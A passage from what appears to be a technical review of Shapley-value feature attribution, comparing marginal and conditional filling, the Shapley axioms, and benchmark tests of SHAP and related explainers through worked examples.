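The second argument is that marginal filling can create unrealistic inputs, and a model's behaviour on these can make its attributions misleading about how it treats realistic ones. The marginal calculation queried the model at (1,−1) and (−1,1), which can't occur when x2 is a copy of x1. Frye and colleagues objected to evaluating models on such "impossible data points" and proposed generating realistic values for the absent features with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns the structure of the data.

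### Models that differ only on impossible inputs

The disagreement is easiest to see with models that give the same output for every row that can occur. When x2 is an exact copy of x1, this is true of the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2.

| Model | Marginal attribution at (1,1) | Conditional attribution at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

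Marginal filling distinguishes the three models only because it evaluates them on inputs that never occur. Conditional filling never uses those inputs, so it can't distinguish the models.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the explanation is for. If the two features come from separate sensors and the second one breaks, only the first model keeps working, so an engineer who wants to know which sensor matters needs the marginal answer. If the two columns can never differ, the models will never behave differently in use, and crediting x1 alone describes the model's formula more than its behaviour.

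Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. In the copied-feature example, leaving x2 out raises feature 1's attribution from 0.5 to 1, although the model hasn't changed. The marginal attribution is 1 either way.

Marginal filling is usually better for testing faithfulness because its attributions depend on which features the model uses, while those from conditional filling also depend on correlations in the data. This advantage is weaker when much of the marginal calculation relies on inputs the model would never receive.

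### Many Shapley values, each unique

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as a justification because the many ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different results.

They also object to averaging over a distribution at all, using an example that Janzing and colleagues repeat. Suppose the model is x1 + x2, the features are independent, and each is either 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 90% of rows and x2 is 2 in 50%, the attributions at the input (2,2) are 0.1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The model treats the two features identically and they have the same value, yet x2 gets five times the credit. Marginal and conditional filling both give this answer because the features are independent.

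Janzing and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because the goal is to explain how the prediction differs from the average, and a value of 2 is more unusual for x2 than for x1. Their reply is convincing if the user wanted to explain that difference.

Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, uses the single-baseline value function and has its own uniqueness theorem. With (1,1) as the baseline, it gives each feature in the example an attribution of 1. The analyst no longer has to choose a distribution but still has to choose the baseline row, and the theorem doesn't determine which row is right for a particular dataset.

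### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the best filling rule depends on the question being asked, with marginal values suited to questions about a particular model and conditional values to those about the process that generated the data.

Chen and colleagues' first demonstration used health-survey records for 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they explained the model with BMI included as a fifth feature, its marginal attribution was zero. Its conditional attribution was nonzero because BMI is correlated with the features the model uses, and those features became relatively less important. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional attributions could help reveal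 when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded, though they acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

One test of marginal Shapley values used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub data to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and up to ten were replaced with their averages, one after another in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

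Much of this result follows from the algebra. In a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. Replacing features in order, starting with the largest positive marginal value, therefore gives the largest possible fall at every step. The experiment also changes each feature while holding the others fixed, as marginal filling does, whereas a real applicant who paid off a debt might change several features at once.

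Chen and colleagues tested the data side with gene-activity measurements from patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest, and ranked all the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The ranking based on conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list.

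This supports conditional filling for finding genes worth studying, because a gene with no weight in the lasso may still affect the response. It doesn't show that conditional values explain the lasso better. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, and found that switching to this model divided the credit among the correlated genes. A researcher can therefore account for correlated genes by changing the model instead of the value function.

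### Simulations with dependent features

Aas and colleagues measured how far standard KernelSHAP is from the conditional Shapley values. They simulated data with 3 or 10 features from known distributions, so they could compute the conditional values by numerical integration or random sampling. For each setting, they trained models on ten datasets of 2,000 rows and explained 1,000 predictions in total. They used 1,000 training rows to estimate each v(S) and evaluated every coalition, so the results contain no error from sampling coalitions.

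Standard KernelSHAP did well on a linear model with three independent, normally distributed features. Once the correlation between the features exceeded 0.05, every version that accounted for dependence was more accurate. The results were similar for skewed data, data in two clusters, and models built from decision trees.

In the hardest test, XGBoost was trained on ten skewed features with many extreme values. The table gives the average absolute error per attribution.

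| How absent features are filled | Average error |
|---|---|
| Marginal (standard KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP's own rule | 1.181 |
| Conditional, using a Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Conditional, assuming a normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Conditional, using similar training rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows for up to three present features, normal distribution for more | 0.199 |

A Gaussian copula keeps the distribution of each feature as it is in the data and models only the links between features as normal.

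The best method's error is about a sixth of standard KernelSHAP's. But Aas and colleagues defined the right answer as the conditional values, so standard KernelSHAP's error of 1.182 mostly measures the difference between two definitions. If they had used marginal values as the truth, standard KernelSHAP would have had only the small error from using 1,000 rows, and the conditional methods would have looked inaccurate. The simulations are strong evidence that the choice of value function matters, even with weak correlations, but they can't show which choice is more faithful.

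Aas and colleagues also explained a real model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. Standard KernelSHAP and their best conditional method gave similar attributions for two features that were almost independent of the others, but very different attributions for two that were strongly dependent on others. They also summed the attributions within groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional method lowered it the most under standard KernelSHAP. The true values are unknown here, even by the conditional definition, because nobody knows the real distribution of the data.

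### Scores as correlation rises

In XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested several attribution methods on synthetic data in which every pair of features had the same correlation, ρ. To score faithfulness, they removed one feature at a time, filled it in from its conditional distribution given all the others, and correlated the size of each change in output with the attributions.

The scores generally fell as ρ rose. On the linear dataset, most methods scored above 0.9 when the features were independent, but LIME's score dropped by as much as 90% when ρ was 0.99. On the neural network whose GT-Shapley scores appeared earlier, SHAPR (the version of SHAP for dependent features) scored 0.80 for faithfulness at ρ = 0.5, compared with 0.65 for ordinary SHAP and 0.52 for LIME.

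Part of the decline may come from the score itself. When two features are highly correlated, each nearly determines the other, so removing one hardly changes the output. In a linear model with two features and ρ = 0.99, the typical change is about a seventh of what it would be if the features were independent. The change depends on the small difference between the removed feature's actual and predicted values, which may have little to do with how much the model relies on that feature. An attribution that correctly describes the model's formula could therefore score badly.

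Conditional filling also lost its advantage in a test by Liu and colleagues, who generated artificial data with the same correlations as a real wine-quality dataset and then explained a decision tree.

| Test | Ordinary SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with conditional Shapley values (GT-Shapley) | 0.825 | 0.945 |
| Faithfulness | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | 0.780 | 0.549 |

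Higher scores are better on all three. SHAPR was closer to the conditional Shapley values, as its designers intended. But it was no more faithful on the single-feature test, and it did much worse after retraining. Liu and colleagues accept that marginal filling suits some applications, and their software can also use it to compute the scores. GT-Shapley scores from the two settings can't be compared directly because their ground truths differ.

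### The cost of conditional distributions

Marginal filling needs only one set of background rows for all coalitions, while conditional filling needs a different distribution for each combination of coalition and input.

The most direct approach is to use only the rows that match the input on every present feature, but the number of matching rows falls quickly as more features are present. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows of independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly. About 1,250 rows match on any three features, and about 10 match on any ten. With twenty features present, usually no row matches, except perhaps the input itself.

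Aas and colleagues relax the matching by giving each training row a weight that falls with its distance from the input, measured on the present features only. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls, and therefore where the result lies between the two value functions. A few close rows dominate when the bandwidth is narrow, which makes the estimate noisy, while a very wide bandwidth weights all the rows equally, which is the same as marginal filling.

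In their experiments, weighting rows worked well when up to about three features were present. With more, assuming a normal distribution or a copula worked better, so their best method switches between the two approaches. Choosing the bandwidth from the data was the slowest part. With a fixed bandwidth, the combined method took about as long as standard KernelSHAP.

Implementations such as SHAPR can be much slower than ordinary SHAP. Liu and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network in 324 seconds with SHAPR and 4 seconds with ordinary SHAP.

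Under conditional filling, even a linear model loses the simple formula it has under marginal filling. Chen and colleagues (2020) derive the conditional values for normally distributed features, and the exact calculation takes on the order of d³·2^d steps, or about 29 trillion for 30 features. The slow part doesn't depend on the input, so a program can do it once and reuse the result for every prediction. A program can also approximate it by sampling coalitions, but sampling converges more slowly when the features are more strongly correlated.

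Another option is the trained surrogate that Jethani and colleagues used for FastSHAP. Evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce errors in a surrogate or an assumed distribution, so a converged run with conditional filling is exact only for the estimated distribution. With marginal filling, a converged run is exact for the listed background rows, and anyone with the same rows and model can reproduce it. Marginal values are therefore easier to use as a reference, but not necessarily more faithful.

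### A comparison with human reviewers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight value functions on tasks such as detecting fraud and assessing credit applications. It used five datasets with 6 to 54 features, and both logistic regression and boosted-tree models. For each value function, the researchers trained a network to produce the attributions, much as FastSHAP does. They then showed model scores and explanations to 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, and recorded 3,735 case reviews. Some reviews included no explanation, for comparison. The rest all used the same display, with a bar chart of the four largest attributions.

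The table gives the results for five of the value functions. The deletion score measures how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain as the researchers remove features in order of importance, and lower is better. The other columns are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the result is the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all the explained cases.

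| Value function | Deletion score | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of means | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight value functions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Conditional explanations still raised reviewers' odds of reporting higher confidence by a factor of 1.58. Joint-marginal explanations, which ignore every link between features, were the clearest to reviewers. The baseline of zeros had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating of the five.

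These results can't show which value function represents the model. Reviewers were judging whether a case was risky, not how the model worked, so a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction might not help them. Marginal and conditional filling had the same average score on the deletion test, so that test doesn't support either value function over the other.

The researchers attribute the differences to the value functions rather than to estimation error, because the networks matched long KernelSHAP runs well. They computed a separate KernelSHAP reference for each value function so that no network was penalised for having a different target. But the match was weaker for conditional filling, where the network agreed with the reference on the top feature in 63% of cases, compared with 80% for marginal filling and 90% for the baseline of zeros. Some of the "conditional" explanations that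 reviewers saw therefore named a different top feature from the conditional reference, and the increase in confidence may partly reflect those errors.

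## Whether exact Shapley values measure faithfulness

After a tester has chosen a value function and computed the exact Shapley values, two of the four premises are still open: that a good attribution must have the Shapley properties, and that closeness to the Shapley values is faithfulness. Even a model with two features raises doubts about both.

### Contribution and deletion in the sickness-score game

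In the sickness-score game from Lundberg and Lee's user study, the output is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is +1, the average of 5 and −3.

If the patient loses either symptom, the output rises from 2 to 5. The deletion effect, which is the output with the feature minus the output without it, is therefore

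2 − 5 = −3

The Shapley value of 5 credits each symptom with raising the score, while the deletion effect of −3 shows that each one is currently lowering it. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so a single attribution can't report both. The Shapley value is a symptom's share of the difference between this patient's score and a healthy person's score, while the deletion effect shows what would happen to the score if this patient lost only that symptom.

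Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 2, and symmetry requires the interchangeable symptoms to get equal attributions, so each gets +1. No method with these two properties can give the symptoms attributions with the same sign as their deletion effects.

The choice of standard can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods. If one method returns (1, 1) and another returns (−3, −3), their ℓ2 distances are 0 and 5.7 from the Shapley reference, but 5.7 and 0 from the deletion effects.

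The two measures can also rank the features differently. Suppose a rash adds 2 to the score whatever the other symptoms are. For a patient with all three symptoms, the Shapley values are (1, 1, 2) and the deletion effects are (−3, −3, 2). Ranked by absolute size, the rash is the most important symptom by Shapley value and the least important by deletion effect.

Deletion effects aren't always the better guide. In the earlier model with two redundant warning signs, a deletion test gives both zero importance. Shapley values and deletion effects agree when features don't interact, because each feature then adds the same amount to every coalition. The more a model depends on interactions, the less Shapley values show about the effect of deleting one feature.

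### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) challenge the first premise in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that the Shapley value's mathematical properties don't make it a good measure of feature importance, and that the values don't suit the purposes people want explanations for.

Additivity is the hardest property to justify, and the uniqueness theorem relies on it heavily. A rule that divides the total equally among all features that aren't null players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition. For the three-feature example, 2·x1 + x2·x3, it gives (1, 1, 1) instead of the Shapley values (2, 0.25, 0.75). Additivity rules this out by requiring separate attributions for 2·x1 and x2·x3, which are then added together. This requirement is natural for a model that is itself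 a sum, but harder to defend for one that multiplies its features or compares them with a threshold.

One reply is to replace additivity with consistency, as Lundberg and Lee do. They build on Young (1985), who showed that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition much like consistency. The equal-division rule fails that condition. If the model lost its 2·x1 term, feature 2 would still add the same amount to every coalition, but its share would fall from 1 to 0.5. Consistency is easier to defend than additivity because a faithful attribution shouldn't change if the model still uses the feature in the same way.

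This reply doesn't resolve the sickness-score conflict, which comes from efficiency and symmetry. Efficiency, the requirement that attributions add up, is useful to someone who has to account for a whole score, such as a lender breaking down a credit rating, but someone who wants to know what would change the score doesn't need it.

In a follow-up paper, *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a residual alongside each Shapley value. The residual is zero when a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so a non-zero residual shows that the feature's contribution depends on the other features. In the sickness-score game, both symptoms would have non-zero residuals.

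Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection*, argue that the axioms can work against someone choosing which features to keep. For example, suppose the value of a set of features is the improvement in a model's accuracy from using them. Three features are copies of one another, and any one of them improves accuracy by 0.6. A fourth feature adds 0.3. By symmetry, the 0.6 is split equally among the copies, which get 0.2 each, so the fourth feature ranks first. Someone who kept only the top-ranked feature would gain 0.3, although any of the copies would have given 0.6.

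Defenders can reasonably answer that Shapley values are meant to divide credit among features, not to find the best small subset. This limits what a Shapley reference can show, because a method can match the Shapley ranking exactly and still do badly on a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-ranked features.

### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the classifier's prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed. Huang and Marques-Silva give examples of classifiers in which irrelevant features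 have larger absolute Shapley values than relevant ones.

For example, suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have no fraud flag or who pass all three identity checks. One applicant has a flag but passes all three checks, so the model outputs 1 for approval. The background data contains all 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no features in equal numbers.

Passing the three checks guarantees approval with or without the flag, and no smaller set does. The checks are therefore relevant and the flag is irrelevant. To find the flag's Shapley value, consider how many checks are already present when it arrives:

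| Checks already present | Change in v when the flag arrives |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4375 |
| 1 | −0.375 |
| 2 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 |

When features arrive in random order, these four cases are equally likely, so the flag's Shapley value is their average, −0.27. The prediction is 0.44 above the background average, which leaves about 0.23 for each check. The irrelevant flag has the largest attribution in absolute value.

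Huang and Marques-Silva also find relevant features whose Shapley value is zero. An example is feature 1 in a model that outputs feature 2 when feature 1 is 1 and feature 3 when feature 1 is 0. At the input (1,1,1), with all eight inputs equally common in the background, the Shapley values are (0, 0.375, 0.125). Feature 1 is relevant because features 1 and 2 together guarantee the output and neither does so alone.

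Whether the zero is unfaithful depends on how the model computes its answer. A program that checks feature 1 first would read features 1 and 2 for this input and never read feature 3, so the attributions describe its steps badly. Another program with the same outputs could compare features 2 and 3 first and read feature 1 only if they differ. It would never read feature 1 here, so the zero would be right. KernelSHAP can't distinguish the two programs because it uses only their outputs.

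One reply to Huang and Marques-Silva is to dispute their definition of relevance. The fraud flag doesn't affect the decision for this applicant, but it makes approval less likely when the results of the checks are unknown. Someone asking why the output is 0.44 above average would want to know that the flag lowered it and the checks more than offset that. The reply is good for that question. But an applicant who asks which facts secured the approval needs to know about the three checks, and the flag's large attribution would be misleading.

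The other reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva propose in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024). One suitable choice sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature is then always a null player. If adding it to S gave a sufficient set, that set would contain a minimal sufficient set without the feature, so S would already be sufficient. In the lending example, each check gets 1/3 and the flag gets 0. In the copying example, the values are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), so feature 1 now gets some credit.

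With this change, the reference is no longer standard KernelSHAP. Showing that a set of features is sufficient requires showing that no combination of values for the other features changes the prediction, and averaging over background rows doesn't do that. A tester who accepts this reply would need another program to compute v, although KernelSHAP's regression could still estimate the Shapley values from v.

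### What attributions reveal about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what users can learn about a model from its attributions. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, which is another name for efficiency.
- The method is linear, so the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their separate attributions.
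- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.
- The user wants to infer how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

Under these conditions, inferring the answer from the attributions can be no better than random guessing. Exact Shapley values meet the first two conditions because they satisfy efficiency and additivity, two of the properties that make them unique.

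Two models, each with one feature, illustrate the main idea. The table gives their outputs at five values of the feature, and each model's output is linear between those values.

| Feature value | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Half the background rows have the value 0 and half have the value 10, so both models' average output over the background is 0. At an input of 5, both models predict 3, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 3 in both. But raising the feature to 6 raises model A's output and lowers model B's. Any rule that uses only the attribution must predict a rise with the same probability p for both models, so it is right about A with probability p and wrong about B with probability p.

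The theorem describes the worst case, and users who know more about the model can do better. For a linear model, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its background average gives the exact coefficient, unless that difference is zero. Choosing background rows close to the input also helps. If every background row had the value 4, the attributions in the example would be +1 for model A and −1 for model B.

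Another reply is that Shapley values were never meant to describe small changes around an input. This makes the theorem a weaker objection to their intended use, but it also means that matching a Shapley reference can't show that a method answers questions about such changes correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then querying the model directly. In the example, one extra model call at 6 is enough.

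*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* shows how this can affect a practical test. The test adds a fixed amount to one feature at a time, so it measures behaviour near the input. On California housing data, 33% of the features that SHAP rated close to zero still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance, compared with 30% for LIME.

The test checked whether the top two features changed the output in proportion to their attributions. Exact Shapley values can fail this test even for a linear model. If the model includes 5·x1 and x1 equals its background average, the Shapley value of x1 is zero, but adding 0.1 to x1 changes the output by 0.5. On the housing data, SHAP failed in 51% of cases and LIME in 33%. LIME fits a model around the input, which may explain why it failed less often.

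### When a small value justifies dropping a feature

Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is not always safe, because a feature can have a marginal Shapley value of zero on every row in the data even though the model depends on it.

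Their example is a function on a ring of points, but four rows are enough. The smaller example uses the model x1·(1 − 4·x2) and the rows (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,1), which also serve as the background.

| Row | Prediction | Shapley value of feature 1 | Shapley value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1,0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0,1), twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction equals x1 on every row, yet feature 1 gets no credit. The predictions can't be determined from x2 alone, because the first two rows have the same x2 but different predictions. Feature 1 gets no credit because of the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur. For the row (1,0), computing v with only feature 1 present requires the model's output at (1,1), which is −3, and this lowers v from 0 to −1. Adding feature 1 when feature 2 is already present raises v from 0 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

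Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the tester goes beyond the real rows and checks the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the separate features can take. A feature's Shapley value is zero across the whole extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues write a feature's Shapley value as A − B, where A averages v over coalitions that include the feature and B averages v over coalitions that leave it out. Both are functions of the input. B can't depend on the feature's value because the feature is always absent. If the Shapley value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A can't depend on the feature's value either. They then show that the step from the model to A is reversible and that reversing it can't introduce a dependence on the feature, so the model must ignore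 the feature too.

They also bound the error when a feature's Shapley values are small but not zero. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and the tester draws both the inputs and the background from the shuffled distribution, in which the features are independent. If a feature's average absolute Shapley value is then at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε, where d is the number of features.

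This bound is often weak. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound improves on this only if ε is below 0.25/d². With 10 features, ε must be below 0.0025, and with 100 features, below 0.000025. The error is also an average over shuffled inputs and could be larger on the real data.

The KernelSHAP version of the bound is d²·(ε + η), where η accounts for the gap between a finite run's estimates and the values they would converge to. To apply it, the tester shuffles each column of the data separately, then uses the shuffled rows as both the background and the inputs to explain. In the four-row example, the average absolute Shapley value of feature 1 rises from 0 to 0.5 under the shuffled distribution.

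The proof relies on the regression's output being a linear function of the coalition values. The SHAP library's ten-feature limit uses a lasso step, which isn't linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover zeros that come from that limit.

The result helps people discard features safely, but Shapley values still don't measure what the model uses on real data. In the example, the prediction always equals x1 on the real rows, so feature 2 is unnecessary there, yet its average absolute Shapley value on those rows is 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features and that their aim is to make a common practice sound.

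### Additive models with known contributions

A tester can avoid some of these disputes by building a model whose workings are known. In a model without interactions, each feature's contribution is its own term. If features interact, the tester must decide how to count their joint effect, and that decision can determine in advance whether exact Shapley values pass the test.

Carmichael and Scheirer test explainers on models that are sums of separate effects, each of which may use one feature or several. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), they use 2,000 randomly generated formulas, along with additive models and neural networks trained on real data. Their earlier paper on the same framework, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), specifies that "SHAP" means KernelSHAP.

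Carmichael and Scheirer compare totals for groups of features, so they don't have to decide how to divide a joint effect. Their algorithm links every effect to the features it uses and puts linked features in the same group. In the three-feature example, feature 1 forms one group with a true contribution of 2, and features 2 and 3 form another with a true contribution of 1. The Shapley values (2, 0.25, 0.75) match both totals. The values (2, 0.75, 0.25) would also match, because the test doesn't check how credit is divided within a group.

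Their main error measure is cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions point in the same direction. The table shows some of the results on real data. A GAM is a sum of smooth curves.

| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
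| FICO credit data, neural network | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | not tested |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP had the smallest error in every case. It also did best on the synthetic formulas, but all the explainers became less accurate as the number of features, interactions and features per interaction grew. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that none of the explainers reliably explains even additive models.

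However, the test can't show that exact Shapley values are unfaithful. Additivity and the null-player condition keep the credit for each effect with the features that the effect uses. Efficiency makes that credit sum to the effect's value minus its background average, which Carmichael and Scheirer add back before comparing. Exact marginal Shapley values therefore have zero error in this test, provided the explainer and the true contributions use the same background and model output. SHAP's remaining errors must come from how it was run, such as with too few coalitions or with the penalty that selects features.

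The test is therefore good evidence about how accurately KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. It does not independently support the premise that attributions are faithful to the extent that they are close to Shapley values, because its scoring rule already follows from the Shapley properties. It also puts SHAPR at a disadvantage, since SHAPR's conditional filling can move credit between groups whose features are correlated.

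### Networks with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on artificial images with informative objects at both the edge and the centre. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights by hand for their tests of attribution methods.

Zhang and colleagues' main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It counts the pixels of several chosen colours and outputs the most common one. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's score, pixels of the other chosen colours lower it, and background pixels have no effect. They score each attribution map from 0 to 1 by how well it covers the right pixels without including others, and a method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

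They tested DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through a network using approximate rules for each layer. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored signs but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately. This result doesn't apply to KernelSHAP or to exact Shapley values. If absent pixels take the background colour, adding a target-coloured pixel always raises the score and adding a pixel of another chosen colour always lowers it, so the exact Shapley values would have the right sign for every pixel.

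AttributionLab also shows how much the choice of filler can matter. Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. It passed with the true background colour, (20,20,20), as the baseline but failed with black, (0,0,0), although the two colours are almost indistinguishable to the eye.

The same experiments suggest that deletion tests can be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the network that behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then ranked the attribution methods using three tests that change pixels and compared these rankings with the ranking based on the known answer.

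| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

For the unpredictable network, the insertion test had almost no Spearman correlation with the known-answer ranking. When a Shapley reference and a deletion test disagree, the deletion test isn't necessarily right.

Lee, Wong and colleagues take a similar approach in *XAI-Units* (2025), but each of their small networks isolates one kind of behaviour. They tested both KernelSHAP and ShapleyValueSampling, a version of the older Shapley sampling method. Both implementations come from Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models. The table gives the mean squared error on 1,000 test inputs, averaged over five trials.

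| Hand-built network | KernelSHAP | ShapleyValueSampling | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.175 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

KernelSHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values for any game when it uses all the coalitions. Lee and colleagues' suggestion that KernelSHAP struggles because it fits a linear model to a non-linear one therefore can't be the whole explanation. KernelSHAP and ShapleyValueSampling estimate the same values if they use the same baseline. On the cancellation network, their root-mean-square errors are 0.69 and 0.23, so the root-mean-square difference between their attributions must be at least 0.45. Most of KernelSHAP's error there is therefore probably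 sampling error, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many coalitions either method used.

Exact Shapley values would also differ from some of the attributions that the benchmark treats as correct. Suppose one feature in the cancellation network adds 3 to the output and a second feature, when present, cancels that contribution. Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by adding the cancelled feature first, which gives (3, −3). The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives (1.5, −1.5).

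For the network in which one feature (the switch) changes another's weight, they use the opposite order. If the weight is 1 without the switch and 3 with it, and the weighted feature equals 1, they assign 3 to the weighted feature and 0 to the switch, while the Shapley values are 2 and 1.

Neither order is wrong, but choosing one decides in advance the question the test was supposed to examine. An exact method would be assigned an error on both networks for dividing the joint effect differently. The weighted-sum network doesn't have this problem, and both Shapley estimators attribute it correctly.

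Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed one-word reply whenever the prompt contains "Bumfuzzle". They then measured how much of the attribution each method gave to that word. For the version of the model that followed the rule most reliably, deleting one part of the prompt at a time scored 1.00, ShapleyValueSampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14. If the word alone determines the reply, the exact Shapley values give it all the credit, so KernelSHAP's low score again suggests estimation error. Deletion does well because the prompt has only one decisive word, which appears once.

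Known-answer tests can also reveal programming errors. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave large attributions to features that don't affect a network's class probabilities, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied to the wrong output, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

### When the known answer describes the data

Some benchmarks define the correct explanation by how researchers generated the data. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), Clark, Wilming and Haufe use classifiers that distinguish shapes made of four blocks on noisy 64-by-64-pixel backgrounds. The correct explanation highlights only the pixels that make up the shapes. They tested 16 attribution methods and found that popular ones often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors.

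Their standard differs from faithfulness to the model because it counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class. This excludes suppressor variables, which by themselves carry no information about the class but help the model remove noise from other features. For example, suppose feature 1 is the signal plus noise, and feature 2 is the same noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. Feature 2 by itself carries no information about the signal, so the benchmark would treat any credit for it as an error, even though the model uses it.

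A faithful attribution for this model should include feature 2, whose marginal Shapley value is generally non-zero. A low score on a standard that excludes suppressors doesn't show that an explanation misrepresents the model, though someone looking for the causes of a disease may have good reason to exclude them. The SHAP examples Clark and colleagues show come from Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based method, so they aren't evidence about KernelSHAP.

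### Testing SHAP against changes inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* studies 116 features of the language model GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained two classifiers (probes) to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. They computed SHAP values for the probes, raised each feature inside GPT-2, and measured the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

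| Probe | SHAP software | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | LinearExplainer | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | DeepExplainer | 0.279 | −0.157 |

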